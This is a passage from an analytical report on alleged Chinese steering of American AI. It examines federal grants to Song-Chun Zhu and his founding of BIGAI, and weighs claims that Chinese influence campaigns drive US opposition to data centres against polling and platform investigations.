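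Some covert cases can be settled without secret evidence, because public information may show whether the foreign activity changed the institution's decision. If a council voted to refuse a data centre before the first foreign account posted about it, the posts did not cause the vote, whoever was paying for them.

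## American research grants and Beijing's general AI institute

Hannas and others who worry about Chinese influence would look for it first in American universities. The career of the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu is a good case to examine because it involves American public money, a Chinese recruitment scheme and an institute that exists to build AGI, and much of it is on the public record.

### From Los Angeles to Beijing

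Zhu took his first degree in China and his doctorate at Harvard. In 2006 he became a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), according to his official Peking University profile, *Song-Chun Zhu*. He specialised in computer vision, the study of how machines can interpret images. In *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, a Newsweek investigation, Tatlow (2023) counted at least $30 million in federal grants for research that Zhu led. The funders included the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for basic research.

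Tatlow reported that the Pentagon kept funding Zhu while he set up "a parallel institute near Wuhan", took a post at a Beijing university with close ties to military research, and joined a Chinese talent programme. The Washington Times (2024) reported that House lawmakers later identified the programme as the Thousand Talents Plan and said he joined in 2010. The institute near Wuhan is probably not the one that Peking University opened in the city in November 2022, because Zhu had left the United States two years earlier.

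Zhu Songchun left UCLA in September 2020. That year the South China Morning Post, in *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US*, reported that he had joined Peking University to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence and would help set up a new institute with the authorities. The new institute became the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city government supported its founding, the national ministries of science and education backed it, and Peking and Tsinghua universities became its partners, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as the only Chinese laboratory with AGI as its sole mission, and defines AGI as software that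 matches or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks.

In 2021, after Zhu had left, the Office of Naval Research made two grants totaling $1.2 million, about 4% of the $30 million, to a project he had once led. A research project can continue after its leader leaves, and the lawmakers did not claim in their public statement that Zhu or BIGAI received any of the $1.2 million.

CSET found that BIGAI had recruited some 30 leading scientists from American and British research universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes. Many had followed Zhu from his UCLA team, and other UCLA researchers went on writing papers with BIGAI staff. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) notes that a 2024 UCLA doctoral thesis still named Zhu as co-chair of the student's committee.

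### The inquiry in Congress

In January 2024 the Republican chairs of two House committees opened an inquiry into the grants. Their announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Inquiry into Taxpayer Funding Streams Funneled to CCP-Backed Researcher* (2024), relied heavily on Newsweek's reporting. The chairs wrote to UCLA, the NSF and the Pentagon asking for records of Zhu's research and awards and for conflict-of-interest rules. According to McKenzie's *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (2024), they also asked for details of any researcher at UCLA, or funded by either agency, who lived in China or had ties to the Chinese Communist Party, which extended the inquiry well beyond Zhu's grants.

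The NSF told Newsweek that it became aware of risks from Zhu's foreign affiliations only "near the end range" of his funding. In 2022, it began using new tools to detect conflicts of interest. The Pentagon replied that the grants involved many researchers, and that international collaboration helped the United States recruit top scientists from around the world, including China. UCLA did not respond when The Washington Times asked about the inquiry.

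The lawmakers also quoted Zhu, saying he had compared the AI race to the race for the atomic bomb in military importance. According to CSET, he told Chinese state bodies that his project was on a par with "two bombs, one satellite", the national programme that gave China nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and satellites. CSET's version concerns importance in general, though the programme had an obvious military side. Zhu was talking to a government that could fund his institute, so he was also pitching for money, much as Sam Altman reportedly did when he told American officials about a Chinese "Manhattan Project". His words are good evidence of what he thought would persuade Beijing, but weaker evidence of what BIGAI does.

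The committees do not appear to have published any findings on Zhu's grants. The House Select Committee on the CCP has since examined American universities' links with China more broadly, in a report by its majority staff, *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025). Since August 2024, the CHIPS and Science Act has barred federal agencies from funding members of "malign" foreign talent programmes. Zhu reportedly joined one 14 years before that, so his membership alone would not have broken the rule at the time.

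### How China recruits scientists

China's schemes for scientists abroad have never required all of them to come home. Hannas told Congress that a 1994 notice from the personnel ministry subsidised scholars living overseas who returned for short periods of work. A 2001 circular from five ministries encouraged such scholars to serve the country "by multiple means". By 2018 the science ministry's guidelines for AI projects allowed project leaders to have a foreign and a Chinese employer at the same time. Membership of a talent programme can therefore mean anything from a few consulting visits to a permanent return.

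Programmes differ in whom they recruit. The FBI describes the Hundred Talents Program as aiming at "a younger talent pool", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to NIH and NSF* (2025), which concerns other researchers. State laboratories recruit through similar schemes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push* mentions some that use a fund for outstanding young researchers overseas.

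State-funded institutes then employ the recruits. BIGAI planned for a staff of 1,000 from China and abroad, far more than a professor could expect to employ at an American university. An institute like this can also support research with no immediate commercial use, and it gives the city and the ministries a say in what its scientists work on.

The system takes advantage of decisions other countries have already made. An American university admits a student, an American agency pays for the research, and years later a Chinese institute offers the former student a job. Beijing never needs the university or the agency to choose differently. A Chinese official who tried to influence the agency might damage the arrangement, because the agency could start checking its grant holders more closely.

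Foreign training and money may also matter less than the congressional inquiry implies. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* concludes that global contributions support Chinese work on general AI but are not its main drivers. CSET is also the research centre that has done most to publicise the transfers.

### The route through Wuhan

The best-known American models learn by predicting the next token, roughly a word or part of one, in enormous amounts of text. Zhu thinks China should try a different approach, which he calls "small data, big tasks". Hannas and colleagues describe two ideas behind it. The first is embodiment, meaning that a system learns by acting in a real environment or a close simulation of one. The second is that developers should give the system values from the start. These values motivate it to explore, and they affect what it learns from experience. According to Hannas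 and colleagues, they are also meant to keep the system in line with the Communist Party's priorities.

Wuhan has become the main testing ground. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. The platform includes Zidong Taichu, a model that handles several kinds of data and has a claimed 100 billion parameters, so Wuhan has not abandoned large models. The Peking University institute opened in the same zone in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. Its executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, had been a professor at Wright State University in Ohio and, like Zhu, had held grants from American defence agencies.

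Zhu and Wu's institute is building what it calls a large-scale social simulator. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a three-dimensional virtual city populated by software agents with their own modelled values. According to a BIGAI scientist, the virtual society contains millions of people. Officials can test a policy on it, watch how the agents respond over time, and use the results to plan or to spot trouble early. Zhu has mentioned monitoring population flow as one use. The developers hope the AI will also become more capable as it learns from human activity.

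By October 2024 the simulator had reached version 1.0. Its makers say it accurately predicts how a society will develop, but Hannas and colleagues report no independent test of this, and predicting a city of millions is a big claim for a first version. Hannas and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an outcome consistent with Western freedoms. Their view is a forecast based on the sponsors' stated aims and China's record of surveillance, and Zhu plays down any connection with existing "city brain" systems. Hannas also has an interest in the matter, since in 2023 he asked Congress for a new national centre to monitor foreign science, which would do much the same work as his own team.

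### Whether Beijing changed American choices

In this case, the claim could apply to the American government, which awarded the grants, and to the UCLA laboratory that spent them.

No public evidence shows that a Chinese official directed the Pentagon or the NSF to fund anything, or that one reached the staff who made the awards. The talent programme reached Zhu, who applied for the money. Scientists influence funders through the projects they propose, so Beijing could have steered funding indirectly, but only if someone in China had shaped the proposals. The NSF's late discovery of Zhu's Chinese affiliations also counts against steering. If its staff did not know about them when they funded him, they could not have been trying to please Beijing.

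The funders might have refused Zhu if they had known about his membership, so their ignorance may have changed the decision. That would count as steering only if the Chinese government had kept them ignorant in order to get the money awarded. In their announcement, the committees do not accuse Zhu of concealing his membership or say that Beijing told him to. The NSF may not have looked, since concern in Congress about these programmes only began to build in 2019.

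The case for steering is a little stronger for Zhu's laboratory. He had a large say in what his group studied, so a government that recruited him had recruited someone who could change the group's research. If he had then moved the group towards topics that Beijing asked for, a foreign state would have steered an American laboratory through its director. Signs of this might include a shift in the group's publications after 2010 that his earlier work doesn't explain, or a research proposal with passages that came from a Chinese ministry, but neither has come to light.

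It is unclear how much weight that absence deserves. The committees asked for records that might contain an instruction, and had strong reason to publicise any they found. Their silence is moderately good evidence against steering if they received those records, but almost none if the agencies and UCLA sent little. An arrangement between Zhu and a Chinese sponsor might also have left no trace in American files.

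The clearest change in this case happened in Beijing. Zhu complained that China kept "chasing the basketball all over the court" by following foreign fashions in AI. In 2023 Beijing's city government adopted measures that included exploring embodied and brain-inspired systems as new paths to AGI. Hannas and colleagues think it almost certain that BIGAI's rise and Zhu's influence helped turn the Wuhan project from an industrial scheme into a project for governing the whole city. If they are right, a scientist with a long record of American funding changed what Chinese officials chose to support. Washington did not ask for or want this change, so this was not steering either.

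CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* recommends that the US government support alternative approaches to general AI, partly because China does. If Washington took this advice, it would be changing its research funding in imitation of China, which Beijing would probably not welcome. The American ban on funding members of talent programmes is another reaction that Beijing did not seek.

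It is also doubtful that the grants reached frontier AI development. They paid for research in fields such as computer vision over many years, and their total is less than a tenth of what a single large training run could cost in 2024. The grants therefore could not have paid for a frontier model, though the work may still have been important, because basic research can matter far more than its cost suggests.

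For the funders, the answer to four of the five questions is therefore "no" or "not shown". For the laboratory, access is plausible, but direction and change are not shown. Because no change is known, the question of persistence hardly arises. The evidence shows only that Beijing benefited from American research funding.

### Why Zhu moved

Some of the benefit would have reached China even if Zhu had stayed in Los Angeles, because American basic research is mostly open and anyone can read the papers. CSET's *Pentagon Faces Questions for Funding Top Chinese AI Scientist* reproduces a similar point that Hannas made to Newsweek: "we don't embargo basic science in any field". Zhu's move gave Beijing things it could not get from papers, such as his judgement, his ability to train others and a network of former students. The United States had already had access to these for at least 14 years.

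Zhu's public arguments suggest a scientific motive. In January 2025 he said that the contest over general AI was also a struggle over who controls the narrative, and that China should pursue several routes to general AI instead of copying the American one. Yuan (2025) reported these remarks in *Song-Chun Zhu*, for a financial news outlet run by a state news agency, which would be unlikely to print anything awkward for the government. Zhu's argument explains what he hoped to do in China and why he would want his own institute, but not why he left in 2020 rather than five years earlier.

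Hostility towards Chinese-born researchers in the United States might help explain the timing of Zhu's departure. Congress had begun to worry about talent programmes the year before. More recent departures suggest that such pressure matters. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent counted at least 85 scientists who had left American institutions for full-time posts in China since the start of 2024, over half of them in 2025. Experts expected the trend to grow as the White House sought to cut research budgets and scrutinised foreign scientists more closely. But those scientists left years after Zhu, under a different administration, and may have had different reasons.

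Both the offer and the climate probably mattered. A hostile climate could make a professor leave UCLA, but the offer of a new state institute explains why he went to Beijing. CSET's view that he was a fairly typical returnee supports this, and its *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* compares the professor with Harry Shum, a Microsoft executive who joined Tsinghua University in the same year. States have long competed for scientists. International Intrigue's *Is China winning the AI talent race?* cites France's recruitment of British chemists in the 19th century and the American and Soviet pursuit of German engineers in the 20th.

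Whether Zhu left mainly because Beijing attracted him or because Washington repelled him matters for American policy, because heavy scrutiny of Chinese-born scientists could drive away the people it is meant to keep. Hannas and Chang seem aware of this, since they want to bar members of talent programmes from federal grants but also give foreign researchers a clear path to American citizenship. His reasons matter much less for the claim about steering, because either way one scientist changed jobs, and UCLA and its funders did not change any decision at Beijing's request.

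### Whether BIGAI has reached the frontier

BIGAI does not appear to have built one of the most capable general-purpose models by 2026. This is partly by choice, since it set out to avoid the kind of model that currently defines the frontier. The Chinese systems that come close to the best American ones are from companies. PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race* discusses new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Someone who believes that large language models will stall might think BIGAI is ahead with a different approach, but its public results so far are not enough to settle that.

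The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a different institute in the same city, has had more effect on the frontier. It released an early Chinese large model, WuDao 1.0, in March 2021. Yang Zhilin worked there before founding Moonshot, and BAAI also incubated Zhipu, according to 罗 (2026) in the Beijing News article *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型*. The institute that contributed most to China's leading models thus did so through language models, the approach Zhu advised against.

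BAAI has since left language models to companies. It now concentrates on world models, which predict the next physical state of a scene instead of the next token, though its director admits that these are at a very early stage. This shift makes Zhu's interest in learning from an environment look less eccentric than it might have in 2023. If such a system overtakes language models, the scientists' move from UCLA could prove a serious loss for the United States. It would still be a loss of people, and there is no sign that Beijing changed an American institution's decisions.

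### Where extraction ends

Linwei Ding's theft from Google was a serious case of extraction, but it did not determine which chip or model Google built next. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation did not steer Anthropic either. They needed it to keep offering a good model. If Anthropic blocks accounts or restricts access in response, the copying will have influenced its decisions in a direction the copiers did not want.

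Theft or copying by a company's employees or rivals also does not show whether a government directed it. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee in a case involving a hidden recorder. Nobody has established that any state was involved.

A recruited insider is the most likely link between extraction and steering. Hannas and Chang want participants in talent programmes to be covered by the Foreign Agents Registration Act, an American law that requires people who represent foreign interests to declare it. This would make most sense for participants who influence what their employers do. A professor who shares results with a Chinese laboratory enables extraction, and the same professor would be involved in steering if they sat on an American grant panel and voted down a project at a Chinese ministry's request. The recorder could also become part of a steering case if a government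 turned out to have the recordings and used them to blackmail an OpenAI manager into delaying a release.

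## Chinese influence campaigns and the American data centre dispute

Companies train and run frontier models in data centres, buildings full of chips that can use as much electricity as a city. In the United States, a county board or town council usually has to approve the site, and many have stopped giving approval. By October 2026, more than 500 American jurisdictions had banned or restricted new data centres, according to *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a "Chinese psyop"*, an article in the political newsletter Popular Information. Some of the restrictions are moratoriums, which halt approvals for a set period.

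Over the same months, Republican politicians, investors and technology companies have claimed that China is behind the opposition. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called it a "Chinese psyop", meaning a psychological operation. If he is right, China can restrict the compute available to American laboratories without approaching any of them.

### The accusation

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) makes the most detailed case that foreign governments and donors influence the American debate. Sam Lyman, head of research at the think tank, which promotes bitcoin, argues that they do so through three channels: state media, a network of left-wing nonprofits, and foreign foundations. He relies on public material such as tax filings, lists of grants and a New York Times investigation, and he leaves open whether the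 channels coordinate.

Lyman's evidence on state media begins in October 2025, when a video from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for a jump in American energy prices. The newspapers China Daily and Global Times criticised data centres the following spring, and the Russian channel RT promoted campaigns for bans in four states. Lyman thinks a double standard reveals the motive, since the Chinese government subsidises electricity for its own AI data centres. But these outlets published under their own names, and few Americans may have noticed. Popular Information found that the CGTN video had about 1,200 views. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* points out that American outlets have also run many stories on the same subject.

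Lyman gives the most prominence to a panel on AI's existential threat, which Senator Bernie Sanders held in the US Capitol on April 29, 2026. Two of the four speakers were Chinese. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and is a Counsellor of the State Council, the Chinese cabinet. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue called the idea of a US-China AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation on safety. Both men had appeared often in Chinese state media. Lyman told WIRED that the panel was "such an obvious psyop" and that it prompted his research.

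Lyman describes the panel as the culmination of an influence campaign, but Sanders had introduced his bill for a national moratorium on new data centres a month earlier, so the panel can't have caused it. The other speakers were American and Canadian professors, and the event was open to the public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told WIRED that American and Chinese officials and experts had held high-level talks before. Lyman also writes that Xue criticised American chip controls on CGTN less than three months before the panel, but by his own dates the gap was 14 months.

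The nonprofits in Lyman's account receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and once consulted for Huawei. In 2023 the New York Times reported that groups he funds repeat Chinese government positions, share staff and offices, and promote each other's work. They include the New York activist centre The People's Forum, the media outlet BreakThrough News and the think tank Tricontinental. Lyman cites a Fox News estimate that Singham gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. In a related case, Indian police charged that the Chinese government was the network's "ultimate paymaster". Lyman cites this accusation too, but later mistakenly calls it a judicial finding.

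Some of the network's output concerns AI. Tricontinental has attacked American chip restrictions since 2021. CodePink, an anti-war group that Singham's wife co-founded, criticised two planned Meta data centres by name in January 2026. Lyman's second report, published in June, examined the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small party that he calls the network's "political arm". He told a House subcommittee in September that the network had been active in 21 local campaigns in 14 states, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout*, a news agency report on the hearing. He said the campaigns had contributed to ten moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects, and had delayed or reduced about $23.6 billion in proposed investment.

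By far the largest sums in Lyman's report come from foreign foundations, but this money is mostly Swiss and British. According to research he cites, six foreign-linked charitable bodies have given over $2 billion to American advocacy groups. The main donors he names are Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, and the Oak Foundation, which was founded by a British billionaire and is run from Switzerland. Most of the $2 billion had nothing to do with data centres. Lyman also reports a narrower estimate that 12 groups opposing data centres had received $39 million from mainly Swiss, British and Danish donors. That is about 2% of the larger total, and it seems to include money the donors gave for other work. The Wyss Foundation has said it gave no grants to oppose data centres.

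The only link Lyman draws between these foundations and the Chinese government is that Oak has paid environmental groups, one of them based in Beijing, to reduce emissions from China's overseas construction programme. A foundation can work with China on emissions without taking its orders on American zoning. If Swiss donors did change American policy, that would be foreign influence by private people, not by a government.

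The foundations matter to Lyman because some of their grantees signed a letter of December 8, 2025, in which more than 230 organisations demanded a national moratorium. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed their bill 107 days later, and Lyman takes the speed as a sign of coordinated advocacy. Lyman may well be right, but American pressure groups routinely coordinate letters and bills, so the interval is very weak evidence of foreign direction. Amuse on X's *Follow the Money*, a partisan newsletter article that also emphasises the 107 days, adds that Sanders called for a moratorium only eight days after the letter, so most of the interval may have been the time it took to write the bill.

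### What OpenAI and X found

OpenAI has published better evidence of covert activity. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The users in both groups probably worked in China. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and used virtual private networks to get around OpenAI's block on Chinese users.

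OpenAI named one group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users asked for short comments and images claiming that data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. For one comic strip, they used a regional newspaper's report on capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. Accounts that were probably fake posted the results on X beside links to genuine news stories. One hashtag, #datacentersuccess, did not fit the campaign's opposition to data centres.

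OpenAI thinks the users belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The users also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Chinese dissidents abroad, some of which it refused to write. They drafted internal reports on how to build believable Facebook personas, keep spare accounts and avoid detection.

The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not President Xi. Their vocabulary resembled that of people connected with China's police, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people or accounts that flood websites with coordinated comments. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the users worked for. It linked them to a wider set of fake accounts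 on X, which had falsely claimed that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

OpenAI placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, devised the scale to compare influence operations by how far they spread. A Category One operation stays on a single platform, and no community outside the operation picks it up. Operations on the middle levels reach several platforms, the mainstream press or celebrities, and a Category Six operation prompts a policy response or a call for violence. OpenAI gave "Data Center Bandwagon" no category, but found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". Its operators used several platforms, so it might belong in Category Two, which includes operations that appear on more than one platform but don't spread beyond their own accounts.

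In August 2026 X announced that it had found a larger group of about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about data centres. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that the examples X released contained the same illustrations as OpenAI's report, so the two companies may have found parts of one campaign. X didn't list the accounts or explain what the others were doing.

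Both companies can see only part of what happens. OpenAI finds operators who use ChatGPT, but it has reported that Chinese planners favour Chinese models running on their own machines. A more careful team that avoided ChatGPT would never have appeared in its records. OpenAI also describes a precedent that makes a larger effort believable. In 2022 a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack a planned rare earths plant in Texas, and it later attacked two other North American mining companies. Outside researchers concluded that the network aimed to damage competitors to China's dominant position in rare earths.

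### The evidence of home-grown opposition

Researchers who monitor social media directly have found little more. Darren Linvill, who helps run a centre at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, said in NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, "We haven't found much." He thought Chinese state media were more interested in promoting China's own data centres than in attacking American ones. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thought China didn't need them because real people were already making the argument.

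Graphika, a company that analyses social media, had followed the online debate about data centres for a year on platforms including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. It told WIRED that Americans were leading the debate and that it had seen no large campaign it could trace to a foreign actor. It did find a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. It also found Facebook pages, often run by administrators in Bangladesh, that were full of artificial images of data centres. The administrators may simply have wanted advertising money.

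Polls suggest that the opposition is too broad for a few hundred accounts to explain. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. A University of Pennsylvania poll, presumably with different wording, put local opposition at 61% in August, up 12 points since the winter, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Socialist groups in New York also seem unlikely to have persuaded Republicans, who opposed a local AI data centre by 52% to 18% in a September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*

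Residents also have their own reasons to oppose data centres. Engadget cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American electricity prices rose 6.9% in the year to February 2026. Data centres explain only part of that rise, but residents can see both their higher bills and the buildings. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, support for new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. Lyman mentions that fall as part of the damage from foreign-funded campaigns, but it could just as easily be the effect of living near data centres.

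The most specific public accusation has been largely discredited. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, was planning a huge data centre called Stratos in Box Elder County, Utah. *Alliance for a Better Utah v. O'Leary* (2026), a complaint filed in July, quotes him telling Fox Business viewers in May that his data scientists had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy. Both denied it. O'Leary had reportedly spoken of millions of dollars from China, but NPR found from the nonprofit's tax documents that its revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

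On June 25 O'Leary posted that he had "no evidence" that China funded either organisation or the people he had named (Fortune, 2026), though he still says that China spreads misinformation about data centres. Fox News also corrected the record. O'Leary had received a legal demand letter before his correction, according to FOX 13, a Utah television station, so his statement is weaker evidence than a voluntary admission would be. NPR's check of the financial accounts is stronger evidence, but it can't rule out payments that went to individuals or were never recorded.

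### Who gains from blaming China

O'Leary has an obvious interest in the dispute, and so do several other accusers. Lyman used to be public policy director at Riot Platforms, which builds and runs large data centres and sponsored his institute's 2026 summit. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, told Axios that Americans' worries about AI made them susceptible to disinformation about data centres. Elon Musk owns X and an AI business that needs data centres. Gavin Baker, a fund manager who raised the possibility of a Chinese-funded campaign on a popular investors' podcast, works in an industry that has invested heavily in AI.

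OpenAI has the same interest, since it needs more data centres than almost anyone, and its report presents them as a foundation of American leadership. It also had a grievance, because some of the fake accounts attacked the company. But Nimmo told reporters that the debate predated the operation and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded. If OpenAI had wanted to discredit its opponents, it would have had good reason to say the opposite, so its judgement that the campaign had little effect is more credible than its general warnings about China.

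Politicians also gain from the accusation. A Republican who wants to defend data centres can blame Beijing instead of disagreeing with angry constituents. The accusation also gives the administration a reason to investigate left-wing nonprofits. Rep. Doggett's office (2026) published a letter objecting to reported plans for tax audits of charities, which it said officials had chosen because they opposed the administration. Some Democrats nevertheless share the suspicion. Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida has spoken of Chinese psychological operations on American platforms, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania described the proposed moratorium as "China First", though a policy can help China even if China had no part in it.

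The Singham-funded groups also have an interest in denying the accusation. They could lose their tax exemptions or face prosecution, so their denials are weak evidence. Linvill and Graphika have less at stake, although both make their living from finding influence campaigns and may be inclined to find more of them.

### What official inquiries have established

In early June 2026 Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and two White House advisers to brief Congress on any evidence of Chinese influence. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate on June 10, the day OpenAI's report appeared. Six House Republicans made a similar request in a letter dated July 21 (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). The letter adds political pressure but no new evidence, since it relies on Lyman's two reports, OpenAI's findings and Fox News. By late October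 neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appeared to have published a finding on data centres.

Singham does seem to be under criminal investigation. Fox News reported on June 29 that a federal grand jury in Manhattan had issued subpoenas about his finances (Nomani, 2026, *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*). Nomani's anonymous sources described suspected financial crimes, and the inquiry covers his funding of left-wing organisations in general. No charges appear to have followed. Even a conviction for money laundering would not show that he took orders from Beijing, about data centres or anything else.

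Congress has tried to get the financial records itself. In July the House Ways and Means Committee issued subpoenas to The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental. It asked The People's Forum for its contracts and communications with foreign entities, details of its donors and its correspondence with Singham (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). Those are the right documents to search for an instruction. In September the committee's chairman, Jason Smith, and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to examine whether charities had helped fund campaigns against data centres.

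The groups did not hand over the records. *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Smith set a deadline of October 20 and threatened to question 21 people under oath. The Tribune's *Neville Roy Singham linked non-profits reject US Congress diktat* reports that The People's Forum and BreakThrough News then refused, and that BreakThrough News argued the threat intimidated journalists and violated the First Amendment. The refusal is weak evidence of who is right, because a guilty media outlet would certainly refuse to show a hostile committee its correspondence, but an innocent one might well do the same. It also means that nobody outside the groups has yet searched their records, the most likely place to find evidence of Chinese direction.

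### Intent, contact and effect

The accusers tend to treat evidence that China wanted something as evidence that China achieved it. Under the test for steering, it helps to ask separately whether the Chinese government intended to influence decisions about data centres (direction), whether it reached the people who make them (access), and whether any decision changed (change).

The evidence of intent is fairly good. State broadcasters published material opposing American data centres, and a contractor with government clients did the same under false identities. Nobody has produced an order from one of those clients, but a Chinese social media team is unlikely to have taken up an American grid operator's auction prices on its own initiative. As far as OpenAI could tell, the clients were provincial governments, and a provincial office buying comic strips does not show that China's leaders decided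 to slow American AI. Most of the activity also targeted the general public, not the councils or legislatures that make the decisions, so it is weak evidence of direction.

Intent is much harder to establish for Singham's network. Zhang reports that Singham has attended at least one Communist Party propaganda forum and has business connections with Chinese media companies. These facts are consistent with a man who takes instructions, but also with a convinced Marxist who likes China and spends his own money. He sold his software company for about $785 million in 2017, according to *Două ONG-uri asociate miliardarului marxist Singham sfidează Congresul SUA* (Vlădescu, 2026). The $278 million would be roughly 35% of that price, before tax, so he would not have needed Chinese funds. Beijing might still direct him without paying him, so his correspondence would be better evidence of intent than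 his bank statements.

The fake accounts made almost no contact, because hardly anyone saw their posts. The Senate panel is a better example of contact, since a State Council adviser spoke at a senator's invitation. PSL organisers also reached local decision-makers by campaigning in their towns. But two links between Beijing and those organisers are unproven. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government directs Singham, and PSL doesn't disclose its donors, so nobody outside PSL knows whether Singham funds it. Some PSL leaders do help run BreakThrough News. According to *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState, one man co-founded both organisations, and the editor-in-chief of BreakThrough News sits on PSL's central committee.

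On PSL's effect, Popular Information objects that the party was active in only 11 of the more than 500 jurisdictions with new restrictions, or about 2%. This comparison is a little unfair to Lyman because it sets his count from June against a total from October that includes restrictions of every kind. In May he had counted 54 local moratoriums across the country, and 11 would be about a fifth of those. Hundreds of places on the wider count, and dozens on the narrower one, restricted data centres without the party's help, which suggests that many of the 11 would have done so too.

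The party may also have chosen campaigns that were already going well. About half of Lyman's $23.6 billion seems to come from one project, a $12 billion campus in DeForest, Wisconsin. According to WDEZ, a local radio station, PSL worked to stop it. To show that the party changed the outcome there, Lyman would need evidence that the project was heading for approval when PSL's organisers arrived and that the other opponents could not have stopped it alone.

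Lyman himself told Congress that "two things can be true at once", meaning that a foreign campaign can exist alongside genuine local concerns. Most of the evidence supports this position, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that opposition to data centres is a Chinese operation. It also leaves open whether the foreign campaign changed any votes.

### Whether moratoriums have reduced frontier compute

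Even if China had secured some of the local bans, they would matter for frontier AI only if they reduced the compute available for training or running the most capable models. Many proposed data centres would never open anyway, and some that do open serve ordinary business software. Developers can also build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. The example is real, though the institute wants a federal moratorium and so has a reason to emphasise how easily developers avoid local ones.

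The commonly cited totals are in dollars of proposed investment, which are hard to convert into lost compute. That would require knowing, for each project, whether it had secured electricity and chips, who was going to use it, how long the delay lasted and what the developer built instead. The dollar figures are still useful for comparing scale. Guthrie's letter cites an estimate that opposition of all kinds had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, almost twice what Lyman attributes to the network's campaigns in 14 states.

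The Stratos project in Utah shows how large a purely domestic effect can be. It was originally going to cover about 40,000 acres and use up to 9 gigawatts of power. After the president of the state Senate raised concerns, O'Leary agreed to shrink it to a quarter of that size. If its power use falls in proportion, the change removes up to 6.75 gigawatts of planned capacity. It is hard to say how much real compute this represents, because nobody had built any of it. NPR credits the change to local residents, and no one has found Chinese money behind them.

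So far, moratoriums have probably delayed some compute and moved much of the rest, but wider restrictions would be harder to avoid. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month freeze on data centres above 20 megawatts, which the governor vetoed in April 2026. A national moratorium would force developers to build abroad. Axios reports that several Wall Street banks regard political opposition as a risk to the AI sector. If that raises borrowing costs, developers can't avoid them by moving to another county. A foreign campaign that tipped one close vote in Congress could therefore affect frontier AI more than dozens of local bans.

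### Western safety ideas in China

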